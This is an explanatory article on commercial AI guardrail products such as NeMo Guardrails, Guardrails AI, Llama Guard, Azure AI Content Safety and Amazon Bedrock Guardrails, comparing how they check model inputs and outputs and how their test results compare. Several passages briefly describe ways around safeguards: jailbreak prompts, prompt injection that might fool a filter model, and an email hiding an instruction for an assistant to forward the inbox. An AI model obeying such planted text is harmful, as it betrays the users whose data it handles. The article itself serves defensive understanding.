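# "Guardrails" as a product: what AI safety tooling vendors sell and what it does

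## How "guardrails" became a name for software

Companies that build with artificial intelligence use the word "guardrail" for a limit on what a language model takes in, writes or does. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, and their makers cannot predict exactly what they will write. Since 2023, software vendors have sold or given away *guardrail products*, which check or steer a language model's inputs, outputs or actions while an application runs. Companies add these products to their own applications, which often run on someone else's model. Five of the best known are NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, the Guardrails AI library, Meta's Llama Guard, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. Their makers promise safer applications, and what the products guard against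 ranges from instructions for making explosives to the name of a competitor.

### One question, two checks

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, introduced its product in *Safeguard generative AI applications with Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2023) with the example of a bank that might not want its online assistant to give investment advice. If a customer asks the assistant whether to move her savings into gold, an *input check* tests her message before it reaches the model. The check applies the bank's *policy*, the written list of what the guardrail should block or require. Investment advice is on the list, so the check stops the message and the customer sees a refusal that the bank wrote in advance.

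If she asks how to report a lost card instead, the message passes and the model writes a reply. An *output check* then tests the reply before she sees it. If the reply fails, the software may edit it or replace it with the same stock refusal. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock now available with new safety filters* includes a demonstration in which a model summarises a call-centre conversation about a cancelled hotel booking, and the guardrail masks the caller's name, email address and booking number in the summary.

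Some of these tests are very simple and only match text, such as a banned word or the eight-character pattern of the booking number in Amazon's demonstration. Harm is harder to spot, so many products use a *safety classifier*, a model that labels a text as safe or unsafe, usually with a category of harm. An example in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) also shows why one check is not enough. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is harmless, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. A check on the input alone would have let the whole exchange through, but a classifier that reads the reply can mark it unsafe, under the category of criminal planning.

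Either check can miss harmful items or stop harmless ones. The *block rate* is the share of harmful items that a guardrail stops, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it stops. A buyer learns little from a vendor that quotes only a block rate, since software that refused every message would score 100%.

### Rails inside the model and rails around it

The bank's two checks sit outside the model, but the model also has limits of its own. Even without such checks, a commercial chatbot will usually decline to help with a threatening letter because its developer trained it to.

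Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA gave these two sorts of limit separate names in *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), a paper about the company's guardrail toolkit. An *embedded rail* is a limit trained into the model itself, such as a learned refusal. Developers mostly produce it through alignment, a stage of training in which people or another model rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the higher-rated ones. A *programmable rail* is a rule that a developer adds around a model without retraining it.

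Alignment and programmable rails differ largely in who can change a rule and how easily. Alignment generally requires a large collection of rated answers for each new limit, and companies that later build on the model cannot easily change the result. The application's own developer writes a programmable rail, can read it back, and can reuse it with a different model. If the bank later decides to offer investment advice, it deletes one entry from its policy. Rebedea and colleagues also count written instructions in the prompt, the text that an application sends to the model along with the user's message, as programmable rails, and call them the most common approach. By that definition, a company that adds the line "do not discuss competitors" to its prompt has built a guardrail without buying a product.

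A programmable rail can depend on an embedded one. In the 2023 version of NVIDIA's toolkit, the input check passes the user's message to a language model and asks whether the instruction would make a model break its moderation policies, yes or no. The quality of the answer depends on how well that model was trained. In NVIDIA's own test, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of harmful prompts with no added rails and close to 99% with both checks switched on, at a false positive rate of 2%. The model provided most of the protection, but the added checks stopped most of the harmful prompts it had let through. Rebedea and colleagues advise developers to use embedded and programmable rails together and, wherever possible, not to rely on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

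"The model has guardrails" may mean that the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, or that a company has put checks around it in one application. Someone who uses the same model through a different application doesn't encounter that company's checks but still gets the trained refusals. If the company switches to another model, it keeps its checks but gets the new model's trained refusals.

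People in the field switch between the two meanings without noticing. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* describes EdChat, a school chatbot that nearly 1,500 students had tried. In it, Simon Chapman, director of digital architecture at South Australia's education department, says that with the public versions of generative AI there were "no guardrails around how students might interact with it." Public chatbots did refuse many requests in 2023, but they lacked a layer that a school system could set for itself. EdChat had one, which checked students' questions and the chatbot's answers.

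Shreya Rajpal, who created the Guardrails AI library, used "guardrails" to mean both embedded and programmable rails in a May 2023 interview, Latent Space's *Guaranteed quality and structure in LLM outputs*. She assumed that OpenAI had "internal guardrails". She also described a developer of tools for content creators who thought that the available models had too many guardrails, because their cleaned-up prose did not sound authentic. Rajpal said her library could require some profanity in the output for a customer like that, using a programmable rail to counteract an embedded one.

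### The launches of 2023 and 2024

Software companies used the name "guardrails" before it was linked to language models. A start-up directory at one.gob.es lists GuardRails, a Singapore firm that helps developers find security holes in web and mobile applications, with a valuation from May 2022. The link to language models came within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Rajpal was building small applications at the end of 2022 and found that they worked well some of the time and badly the rest. She could control them only through the prompt, where she could put instructions in capitals and add exclamation marks. In response, she created a library called Guardrails, whose code repository dates from 29 January 2023, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Its building block is the *validator*, a reusable test that the library applies to a model's input or output.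 By May there were about 20, including tests for whether web addresses worked and database queries ran. Rajpal told Latent Space that the most popular feature was the guarantee that output would have the right structure and data types. The name "guardrails" suited the library well enough at this stage, when it was quality control for programmers and very little of it concerned harm.

NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails on 25 April 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots*, 2023). The company's launch post, Cohen's *Right on Track*, divides the toolkit's uses into topical, safety and security guardrails. Topical guardrails keep a customer-service bot from chatting about the weather or, in SiliconANGLE's example, a dentist's bot from revealing the receptionist's salary. Safety guardrails filter unwanted language and help prevent *hallucinations*, false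 or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Security guardrails restrict which outside applications the software may connect to. Cohen introduced all three as a way to keep AI-powered applications safe, so the label covered limits on subject matter as well as limits on danger from the start.

Microsoft, by contrast, first presented its product as content moderation, the detection of abusive material on websites. *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) announced a public preview on 23 May 2023 without using the word "guardrails". It offered the service to social media platforms and game companies for screening posts, usernames and live streams, and mentioned further down that Bing and Microsoft's OpenAI service already used the same models to filter prompts and generated text. *Announcing General Availability of Azure AI Content Safety* (Han, 2023) followed on 17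 October, also without the word, but Microsoft wrote in an accompanying feature about EdChat, a school system's chatbot, that the service "provides guardrails". The product had the same name and the same four categories of harm (hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm) as in May, but Microsoft now put customers with chatbots first, ahead of platforms that needed to moderate their users.

By the autumn Guardrails was a company as well as a library. Rajpal (2023) introduced the company in *Hello World!* on 31 August and gave its mission as ensuring "safety, reliability, and robustness" in AI applications. It formally launched on 15 February 2024, with $7.5 million from investors and an online collection of 50 ready-made validators. The press release, which TMCnet ran as *Guardrails AI is Solving the LLM Reliability Problem for AI Developers* (2024), calls the library a "safety layer".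 Its examples of what needs enforcing include an attorney who never cites invented cases and a support agent who knows not to recommend a competitor. On the library's download page, Guardrails AI now puts risk detection first and structured data second, roughly the reverse of Rajpal's early users' priorities.

Amazon previewed its product on 28 November 2023 as Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock is the AWS service through which customers rent language models from several developers. General release followed on 23 April 2024, according to AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock is generally available* (2024), with new filters for criminal misconduct, private information and attempts to trick the model into misbehaving. AWS was unusually consistent in its terms. In both its preview and release notices, it used "built-in protections" for what the models already have and "guardrails" for what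 the customer adds. CIO Dive was less consistent. It reported the preview as part of a push by technology providers "to set guardrails around AI development", a third meaning closer to regulation or corporate restraint, and two paragraphs later used the same word for Amazon's filters.

Meta recommended guardrails to developers before it offered any under that name. Inan and colleagues report that the Responsible Use Guide for Llama 2, Meta's openly available model of 2023, recommends guardrails on all inputs and outputs of products built on generative AI. They considered existing moderation services, including Azure's, a reasonable starting point but not sufficient, because these services enforced one fixed policy and did not distinguish between a user asking for something dangerous and an AI providing it. They presented their own alternative, Llama Guard, in a paper dated 13 December 2023.

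Two months later, outside researchers were treating all of this as one kind of thing. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) called guardrails "a core safeguarding technology" and compared Llama Guard, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI. A footnote listed others on the market, including Azure AI Content Safety, an unnamed OpenAI solution and "Google Guardrails for Generative AI". The paper left these out of the comparison because they were not open source or came with too little detail to reproduce. It defines a guardrail as an algorithm that examines a model's input or output and decides whether and how to act to reduce the risks in it, so a moderation service counts, whatever its maker calls it. But it later says that ChatGPT and similar models can produce toxic text "even with guardrails in place", a phrase that a reader could easily take to include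 the model's own training.

### How far the label stretches in 2026

The large cloud vendors have since settled on the word. Amazon's product is now called Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, and AWS describes a guardrail policy as a "configurable set of rules" for catching problems including factual errors and toxic content. Microsoft defines a guardrail as "a named collection of controls" in the documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Each control specifies a risk, the points at which to scan for it, and what to do when it is found. Microsoft's reference pages now list the content filters for the four familiar categories of harm under Foundry guardrails. Microsoft also advertises on its sales page, *Foundry Safety*, that customers can "build robust guardrails for generative AI".

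The terminology has sometimes confused customers. On Microsoft's question forum in April 2026, Jonathan (2026), in *What is the architectural relationship*, asked whether Azure AI Content Safety and Foundry's guardrails were the same thing, and complained that the documentation was unclear. The question is fair, since the service began as a moderation tool and its functions now overlap with those of a guardrail system.

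Smaller firms have applied the name more widely. Mitchell (2026), in *Revenium launches Guardrails to block rogue AI calls*, reported on 3 August that Revenium, which sells tools for tracking what companies spend on AI, had launched a product called Guardrails. It stops a request before it reaches the model's provider, as an input check would, but its rules depend on which organisation, product, agent, model or type of task is involved. A team can block every call to a newly released model, Claude Fable 5 in Revenium's example, until someone has reviewed its price and intended use, and can attach a message telling developers why their request failed. Such a rule would not stop a request for bomb-making instructions sent to an approved model within budget. Revenium's software arguably counts as a guardrail product, since it controls what an application may do while it runs, but its main purpose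 is to limit spending.

A1 Technologies, an Australian firm, launched a service called Guardrails in November 2026, and software is a small part of it. Page (2026), in *A1 Technologies launches AI governance service for mid-market organisations*, describes a service that runs in quarterly cycles. A1 begins with a fixed-price survey and gives the client a compliance score for how much of its AI is known, owned, controlled and recorded. The score doesn't measure what the AI says, so a bank could earn an excellent one and still have an assistant that tells customers to put their savings into gold. A1 then writes policies (one client might allow ChatGPT in marketing and block it in finance), manages the AI tools in use, and reports to executives. Only the management stage puts software between an employee and an AI tool, and A1 uses Microsoft's software for this.

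## Toolkits for developers: NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and the Guardrails AI library are free, open-source kits that developers use to build their own checks. Neither comes with a finished policy, so the developer decides what the application should refuse, writes the rules in a form the software can run, and chooses what happens when a message breaks one. NVIDIA designed NeMo Guardrails to steer whole conversations, while Guardrails AI began by checking single outputs.

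### Steering a conversation in three steps

Suppose a shop wants its chatbot to stay out of politics. Customers can raise the subject in too many ways for a list of banned words to catch. In the 2023 design that Rebedea and colleagues describe, NeMo Guardrails sits between the customer and the language model and handles each message in three steps.

NeMo Guardrails first turns the message into a short standard description, which NVIDIA calls a canonical form. The developer has written a few sample messages, such as "Who should I vote for?", under the description "ask about politics". When a customer writes "What do you make of the new tax bill?", the software finds the stored samples closest in meaning, shows them to the language model with their descriptions, and has the model describe the new message in the same style. The model should write "ask about politics".

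The software then looks for a *flow*, a short script of what the user and the bot do in turn. Developers write flows in Colang, a language NVIDIA designed as a mixture of English and Python. The flow for politics needs only two lines, "user ask about politics" and "bot inform cannot answer". Because the customer's message matches the first line, the software takes the second as the next step without calling the model. When no flow matches, the model generates a next step, using the existing flows as a guide. A travel bot with a flow for booking bus tickets could generate a similar one for flights.

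In the third step the model writes a reply to fit, here a polite refusal. The developer can also fix the wording in advance.

The flow is a firm rule, but it takes effect only if the model describes the message correctly. NVIDIA tested this with 231 ordinary, undisguised messages from bank customers, covering 77 kinds of request. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave the developer's exact description for 77% of them. The newer gpt-3.5-turbo did so for 38%, largely because it often used different wording. When the software also accepted descriptions that were close in meaning, the figures rose to 82% and 73%. If the model described the question about the tax bill as "ask for an opinion", the message might not trigger the politics flow, and the bot might answer the question.

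The design was also slow and expensive, because a message could need up to three calls to the model, made one after another. Rebedea and colleagues put both the cost and the delay at about three times those of an ordinary reply.

### Checks that ask a model yes or no

NVIDIA supplied ready-made safety checks on inputs, outputs, facts and hallucinations, each of which worked by prompting a language model with a yes/no question. For the output check, the question was whether the reply was "legal, ethical and not harmful to any person", and the result depended on how the model interpreted those words. Developers could rewrite the question, and Rebedea and colleagues expected some to do so, since organisations disagree about what a chatbot may say.

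The fact-checking rail was for applications that look up documents before they answer. It gave the model the relevant passage and the draft reply, and prompted it to judge whether the passage supported the reply. NVIDIA tested it on an equal mix of correct answers and plausible false ones, so guessing would have scored 50%. Both OpenAI models classified about 80% of the answers correctly.

The hallucination rail checked answers without a reference document. It put the customer's question to the model several times, then asked the model whether one of the answers agreed with the rest. This can catch made-up answers, which tend to differ each time, but it misses a falsehood that the model repeats.

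NVIDIA tested the rail on 20 questions with false premises, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. Text-davinci-003 could not recognise such questions by itself, and the rail caught 70% of them. Gpt-3.5-turbo declined or hedged on 65% of the questions by itself and 95% with the rail. In NVIDIA's sample configuration, a reply that failed the check still reached the user, with a warning that it might be wrong.

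### How much the rails added

NVIDIA tested the input and output checks on 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts. The harmful ones came from a collection of attempts to make a language model misbehave, compiled by the AI developer Anthropic. NVIDIA drew them at random from the attempts that people had rated most successful.

| Model | Harmful prompts blocked, no rails | Harmful prompts blocked, both checks | Gain from the rails | Helpful prompts blocked, both checks |
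|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 93% | about 99% | about 6 points | 2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 24% | 97% | 73 points | 5% |

Neither model blocked any helpful prompts without the rails. The software and the prompts were the same in both rows, so the difference in gain comes from the models. Gpt-3.5-turbo's own training accounts for most of its 99% block rate, but with text-davinci-003 most of the blocking came from the rails, and the input check alone brought the block rate to 87%. If text-davinci-003 also answered the yes/no questions, as the paper's wording suggests, it was far better at recognising a harmful request than at refusing one.

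A shop whose bot received 10,000 harmless messages a day would block 200 of them at the lower false-positive rate and 500 at the higher. The block rates may also overstate how well the rails work, because the harmful prompts came from an existing collection, not from people trying to get around NVIDIA's checks in particular.

### The current version

Those results describe software and models from 2023. NeMo Guardrails now has two engines, which NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* compares. The older one still runs Colang conversations, including flows like the one for politics. The newer one, IORails, runs only checks on inputs, outputs and tool calls (requests that a model makes to other software, such as a booking system). NVIDIA recommends letting the toolkit choose the engine, in which case it uses IORails whenever the developer's configuration needs only those checks. NVIDIA's *Colang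 2.0 Guide* still describes that version of the language as a beta.

The toolkit has 33 built-in rails. Some still ask a general model a yes/no question, but developers can instead use models NVIDIA built to detect harmful content, departures from the topic and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its limits. They can also add other companies' checks. Rebedea and colleagues said in 2023 that they hoped to supplement the yes/no prompts with specialised models.

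Much of the recent work is about speed. The toolkit can run several checks at once, and IORails can also start generating the main model's response while the input checks are still running, then discard it if one fails. An application that needs only input and output checks can therefore avoid the threefold delay of the three-step design. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the output checks cover only a model's final answer, not the reasoning that some models write out first. An application that showed customers this reasoning would be showing them unchecked text.

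### NVIDIA's promise and its small print

In the April 2023 launch post, Cohen wrote that the release included "all the code, examples and documentation businesses need to add safety" to applications that generate text. He also wrote that virtually any software developer could use it and create new rules with a few lines of code.

In the paper that followed later that year, Rebedea, Cohen and three colleagues advise developers not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety. They explain in an appendix that the example rails are not meant as "out-of-the-box safety features" and strongly recommend that developers customise and strengthen them. They also want developers to test their rails thoroughly before the public uses the application. The post did say that building good guardrails is a hard problem that needs much more research. Even so, a manager who read only the post could reasonably have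 concluded that a few lines of code would make a chatbot safe, without the further work the paper recommends.

The same gap exists in 2026. NVIDIA advertises guardrails that keep applications "safe, reliable, and aligned" on its product page, but warns in the code repository that the built-in guardrails "may or may not be suitable" for a given product. It also calls evaluating a chatbot's safety an open research question there.

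The product page also advertises that running five guardrails in parallel improves compliance with a company's policies by 1.4 times (1.5 times elsewhere on the page) and adds about half a second of delay. Such a ratio means little without the starting rate. In the 2023 test, for example, the rails multiplied text-davinci-003's block rate by four and gpt-3.5-turbo's by 1.06.

### A pizzeria's bot and its competitors

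Rajpal's library, Guardrails AI, checks text against a specification. In 2023 developers wrote the specification in RAIL (Reliable AI Markup Language), which resembles HTML. The specification listed the fields the output should contain, with a description of each, its validators, and what to do if validation failed. The library added the descriptions to the prompt to make a good answer more likely, then checked the answer field by field.

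Rajpal told Latent Space that friends who weren't engineers had picked up RAIL, but that people asked her about this choice of format more than anything else. She was already planning a version for programmers who disliked it. The library's 2025 introduction uses ordinary Python code instead, and existing RAIL specifications still work.

Rajpal's course *Safe and reliable AI via guardrails* uses a customer-service bot for a small pizzeria, which must not mention competitors. Suppose a customer asks for a good calzone and the model recommends Tony's, a rival across the street. The developer has given the competitor validator a list of rivals, so the reply fails, and the library responds in the way the developer chose. It can send the model the error message and ask for a new reply. In Guardrails AI's example, that message ends with a request to avoid naming those competitors next time. Asking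 again requires another call to the model, and the second reply may also fail. The library can instead remove the name, which may leave an odd sentence, or block the reply and report an error, in which case the application shows the customer something else.

Competitors can be hard to detect by name, since "Tony's order is ready" may refer to a customer. The course's validator looks for an exact match or uses named-entity recognition, in which a model picks out the names of people and companies, with a threshold for what counts as a match. In the library's example, where Apple is on the list of competitors, the proverb about an apple a day passes and a sentence about Apple's new iPhone fails. A recommendation for "the place across the street" would probably pass because it doesn't name a competitor.

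### What a validator can guarantee

Guardrails AI launched in February 2024 with the Guardrails Hub, an online collection of validators. According to the press release on TMCnet, developers could combine validators to "explicitly enforce the correctness guarantees and risk boundaries" they needed. The company's launch post, *The Future of AI Reliability Is Open and Collaborative* (2024), suggested using them to validate AI-assisted medical diagnoses and to ensure that financial decisions complied with regulations.

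The first validator the post demonstrates is much simpler. It tests whether a name starts with a capital letter, so "Sarah" passes and "john" fails. "Guarantee" is the right word for a rule like this, because the program compares the text with a pattern and gets the same result every time. If the developer blocks failures, no lower-case name will get through. Many of the 65 validators now in Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* are similar, testing whether a text is exactly two words long, whether a number falls within a range, or whether data follows the rules of JSON, a common data-exchange format.

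Even these guarantees cover only the output's format. "Xqzt" would pass the capital-letter test, and a phone-number pattern will accept an unassigned number. An AI-assisted diagnosis can have every field in the correct format and still name the wrong disease.

Other validators depend on a trained model's judgement. The catalogue says that Bias Check "validates that the text is free from biases" and that Politeness Check ensures polite output. It uses similar wording for a validator that checks for valid JSON. The library can guarantee that text failing a check goes no further, but a trained model can miss an insult or mistake a joke for one. In the library's example, the toxic-language validator has a threshold of 0.5. A developer who makes it stricter will catch more abuse but also block more harmless sentences.

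Politeness Check and several other validators query a language model. Rajpal's course introduces guardrails as a remedy for the fact that a language model may not give the same response twice, but these validators have the same weakness. In February 2025, Guardrails AI, evidently aware that detectors vary, launched a benchmark comparing the performance and speed of 24 guardrails in six categories.

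The catalogue also groups validators that protect a business's customers with validators that protect only the business. Its "brand risk" heading includes Bias Check, Competitor Check and a validator that tests whether a text contains negative statements about a business called Sky Electric. A pizzeria may well need both sorts of check, but only the bias check helps its customers.

### Guardrails AI in 2026

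A developer who installs a guardrail runs someone else's code. NIST's *CVE-2026-31233 Detail*, a 2026 entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a weakness in the installer for Guardrails AI's Hub. Versions up to 0.6.7 could run a script named in data that the installer had not properly checked.

On 11 May an attacker published a malicious version of the library on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install software. Security researchers spotted it within about two hours, according to NIST. The maintainers found no evidence that user data had leaked through their systems, but they told anyone who had installed that version to replace the passwords and access keys on the affected machine.

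The company also closed the Hub's installation service and the servers that ran some validators' models for customers. Its migration guide gives the cutoff as 6 August 2026, though a later profile of the company gives 25 August. The validators are now ordinary public packages on PyPI. Customers who use validators with larger models have to run those models on their own machines or servers.

On 9 September Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, announced that it had bought Guardrails AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*, calls Harvey the most valuable company in legal AI and says it has more than 3,000 customers. Harvey's software agents now work on legal tasks for hours or days, and the company wants to catch their errors before the work reaches a client. Harvey also acquired Snowglobe, a Guardrails AI product that tests agents on simulated users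 before real users encounter them.

Harvey (2026) reports more than 250,000 downloads of the guardrails library a month, compared with the 10,000 that Guardrails AI reported when the Hub launched. In the announcement, Harvey calls Guardrails AI "an AI security platform for agents", while Guardrails AI called itself an "AI assurance company" in a 2024 press release. Harvey did not say in the announcement what it planned for the open-source library. Developers can still use the code, but Rajpal, co-founder Zayd Simjee and their team now work on Harvey's products.

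## Filters and cloud services: Llama Guard, Azure AI Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

Developers using NeMo Guardrails or Guardrails AI can connect either toolkit to a ready-made filter for the harder judgements. Llama Guard, Azure AI Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails each include a list of harms and software that looks for them. Meta lets developers download Llama Guard and run it on their own machines, while Microsoft and Amazon rent out their filters as cloud services.

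### How a language model becomes a classifier

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to label messages as "safe" or "unsafe". Inan and colleagues built it from the smallest version of Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to keep running costs low. For each check, the application sends the model a text with four parts: the policy, written as a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions; an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot; the conversation; and the format for the answer. The model outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the categories that the message falls under.

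The tiger conversation needs two such checks. The model should write "safe" for the user's question, and "unsafe" and "O3", the code for criminal planning, for the chatbot's advice to steal the animal. The same model does both checks, with a small change in the instruction to specify whether to judge the user or the chatbot. The probability it gives to the word "unsafe" also serves as a score, so a developer can choose how high that probability must be before the application blocks anything.

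Meta's sample policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. If a user expresses an intent to self-harm, even a supportive reply breaks the policy unless it includes links to health resources.

Meta took the prompts for Llama Guard's training data from a dataset Anthropic had made for harmlessness research, and generated the responses with one of its own Llama models. Meta's in-house red team, which normally attacks models to find their weaknesses, labelled 13,997 prompt-response pairs according to the sample policy. Meta then altered some of the examples so that the model would learn to follow whatever policy it received. In some cases it deleted the category that an example violated and changed the label to "safe". In Llama Guard's output, "safe" therefore means only that a text breaks none of the rules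 supplied with it. If a developer has removed weapons, violence and crime from the list, a request for bomb-making instructions should come back as "safe".

### A large lead on Meta's own test

Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation tool using *AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the block rate, and precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful. A filter that blocks more readily usually gains recall and loses precision. AUPRC summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds as a single score, with a maximum of 1.

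| Test set | Who set the labelling policy | Llama Guard | OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts | Meta | 0.945 | 0.764 |
| Meta's responses | Meta | 0.953 | 0.769 |
| ToxicChat, messages from real users to chatbots | Other researchers | 0.626 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | OpenAI | 0.847 | 0.856 |

Llama Guard had a large lead only where Meta wrote the policy. More than two thirds of the unsafe prompts in Meta's data concern criminal planning, weapons or drugs, and OpenAI's tool had no category for any of these. OpenAI's tool scored 0.035 on weapons and 0.085 on drugs, which mostly shows that Meta was testing it on content it wasn't built to find. Llama Guard also led on violence and hate, which both tools cover, by 0.857 to 0.666. But Meta also used its own guidelines to define what counted as hateful, and had trained Llama Guard on other examples from the same collection.

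Llama Guard lost only narrowly on OpenAI's set, even though it had not trained on OpenAI's policy and received only the policy's categories with short descriptions. When Inan and colleagues added two to four examples for each category, its score rose to 0.872, slightly ahead of OpenAI's own tool. A company with an unusual policy could get a decent filter by writing the policy down and adding a few examples.

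A buyer can't tell from AUPRC how often a filter will block legitimate customers. At one fixed threshold, Llama Guard caught 86% of the unsafe prompts in Meta's test set, with a precision of 88%. If the test set had the same mix of safe and unsafe prompts as Meta's full collection, the false positive rate was about 11%. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, caught 95% when prompted to do the same job, but by the same calculation it would have flagged about 35% of the harmless prompts. Ordinary customers would probably trigger fewer false positives, because even the harmless prompts in the test set came from a collection built to study harmful conversations.

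Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard learned its task only from English examples and may do worse in other languages. It may also be vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in the text that a model reads, so a message that tricks the chatbot might also trick the filter. Meta has released several successors, including Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, which has 12 billion parameters and classifies images as well as text.

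### Azure AI Content Safety and degrees of harm

Azure AI Content Safety scores content by severity, which reflects its origins in content moderation. Moderators need to know how bad a post is as well as whether it breaks a rule. The version that Inan and colleagues tested in 2023 gave each text or image a whole number from 0 to 6, with 6 the most severe, for each of its four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

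The customer then decides which severity levels to block. A company that runs a war game might let players describe a battle and block only the most severe violence, while a school might block anything above the mildest level. Both could use the same classifier and get the same scores, but set different thresholds for blocking.

Azure's scores are easy to confuse with Llama Guard's. Llama Guard gives even a minor offence a high score if it is confident that the text breaks the policy, whereas Azure's scores measure how severe the text is, not how confident the classifier is. Inan and colleagues therefore couldn't calculate an AUPRC for Azure, so they tried each severity level as a cut-off and kept the one that worked best.

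Azure caught 52% of the unsafe prompts in Meta's test set, while Llama Guard caught 86%. Azure's results varied widely by topic. It caught 96% of the self-harm prompts, though there were only about two dozen of them. It caught about 10% of the prompts on drugs, for which it had no category. A buyer worried about drug dealing would have needed another filter or a custom category, which Microsoft lets customers build.

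The four categories also don't cover attempts to manipulate the model or false statements in its answers. Microsoft added checks for both in 2024. Prompt Shields looks for jailbreaks in the user's message and for instructions hidden in documents, such as text in an email telling an AI assistant to forward the whole inbox. Groundedness detection compares a model's answer with source material that the application provides and flags claims that the material doesn't support. An answer that repeats an error in the source still passes.

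### Amazon's six safeguards

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails has the widest range of safeguards of the three. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes six, which customers can combine. *Build responsible AI applications with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, an AWS walkthrough from June 2025 reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, sets up all six for a health insurer's assistant.

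| Safeguard | What it looks for | In the insurer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks | Blocks a user who feels like hurting someone |
| Denied topics | Subjects that the customer describes in plain language | Blocks a question about whether a sore throat is Covid |
| Word filters | Exact words or phrases | Blocks a question about the insurer's "financial performance" |
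| Sensitive information filters | Personal details | Blocks a request to send a lab report to an email address |
| Contextual grounding checks | Answers that stray from the source or the question | Uses a threshold of 0.7 for both |
| Automated Reasoning checks | Answers that conflict with written rules | Marks a promise to process a claim in three days as invalid, because the minimum is seven |

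AWS presents all of these as the guardrail working properly, but some of the blocks are debatable. The user with the sore throat also asked what the insurance would cover, which is what the assistant is for, and got no answer. The person who felt like hurting someone was confessing to a feeling, and a stock refusal may not be the best response.

AWS also lets organisations make a guardrail compulsory, because developers can forget to switch one on. In April 2025, it introduced a setting that rejects any model request that doesn't use the required guardrail (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*). A year later, it let organisations enforce guardrails centrally across all their AWS accounts (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). Customers can also apply the filters to models that run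 outside Amazon's cloud.

### Checking an answer with logic

Automated Reasoning checks work differently from the other five safeguards. They use automated reasoning, a branch of computer science that applies mathematical logic to establish whether a statement follows from a set of rules. For example, a company's HR handbook might grant paid parental leave only to full-time employees who have worked there for at least 12 months.

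The HR team first uploads the handbook. Language models in Amazon's service pick out the variables that matter, here full-time status, months of service and entitlement to leave, and turn the text into a formal rule:

*entitled* if and only if (*full-time* and *months* ≥ 12)

The service reports how closely the rules match the handbook and links each one to the sentences it came from. The team corrects any mistakes and tries some test questions.

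An employee then tells the HR chatbot, "I joined full-time eight months ago. Can I take paid parental leave?" The chatbot replies, "Yes, you can." Language models translate the exchange into the same variables: *full-time* is true, *months* is 8 and *entitled* is true. The logic software checks whether these values are consistent with the rule. They aren't, because 8 is less than 12, so the service returns "invalid" and identifies the rule the answer broke.

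If the chatbot had replied that the employee wasn't entitled yet, the result would have been "valid". If the employee hadn't mentioned a start date, a plain "yes" would have been "satisfiable", Amazon's term for an answer that could be true or false depending on unstated facts. The service can also report that the wording was too ambiguous to translate.

### Amazon's case, and "provably truthful responses"

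Companies usually judge a chatbot's accuracy by checking a sample of its answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) argues that logic can instead provide "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a business's rules. AWS recommends Automated Reasoning checks for regulated industries, where a firm may have to show why an answer was right.

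The method's advantage over asking a second model whether an answer looks correct is that the result comes with a reason, which a person can inspect and the application can send back to the chatbot for a rewrite. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) describes a system for managing power cuts, developed with the consultancy PwC, that rewrites response plans in this way. The method suits rules with several interacting conditions well, such as those for mortgages or employee benefits, because logic software doesn't skip any of the conditions.

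AWS goes further on its product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, and promises "provably truthful responses". The software can prove only that an answer agrees with the policy the customer uploaded. If the HR team changed the qualifying period to six months but forgot to upload the new handbook, the check would still mark the correct "yes" as invalid.

The documentation is much more careful. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that a "valid" result covers only the parts of an answer that the policy's variables capture. Its example is a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check might accept the claim.

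The logical test is exact, but it relies on language models to extract the rules and translate the answers, and language models' errors are what the check is supposed to catch. If they translated "I joined eight months ago" as 18 months, the proof would be valid but based on the wrong number. AWS acknowledges that accuracy depends on the translation. In June 2026 it released tools that rewrite a policy until it passes the customer's tests and reduce ambiguous translations. AWS said in the announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy. The tools help only if the customer's tests have the right answers.

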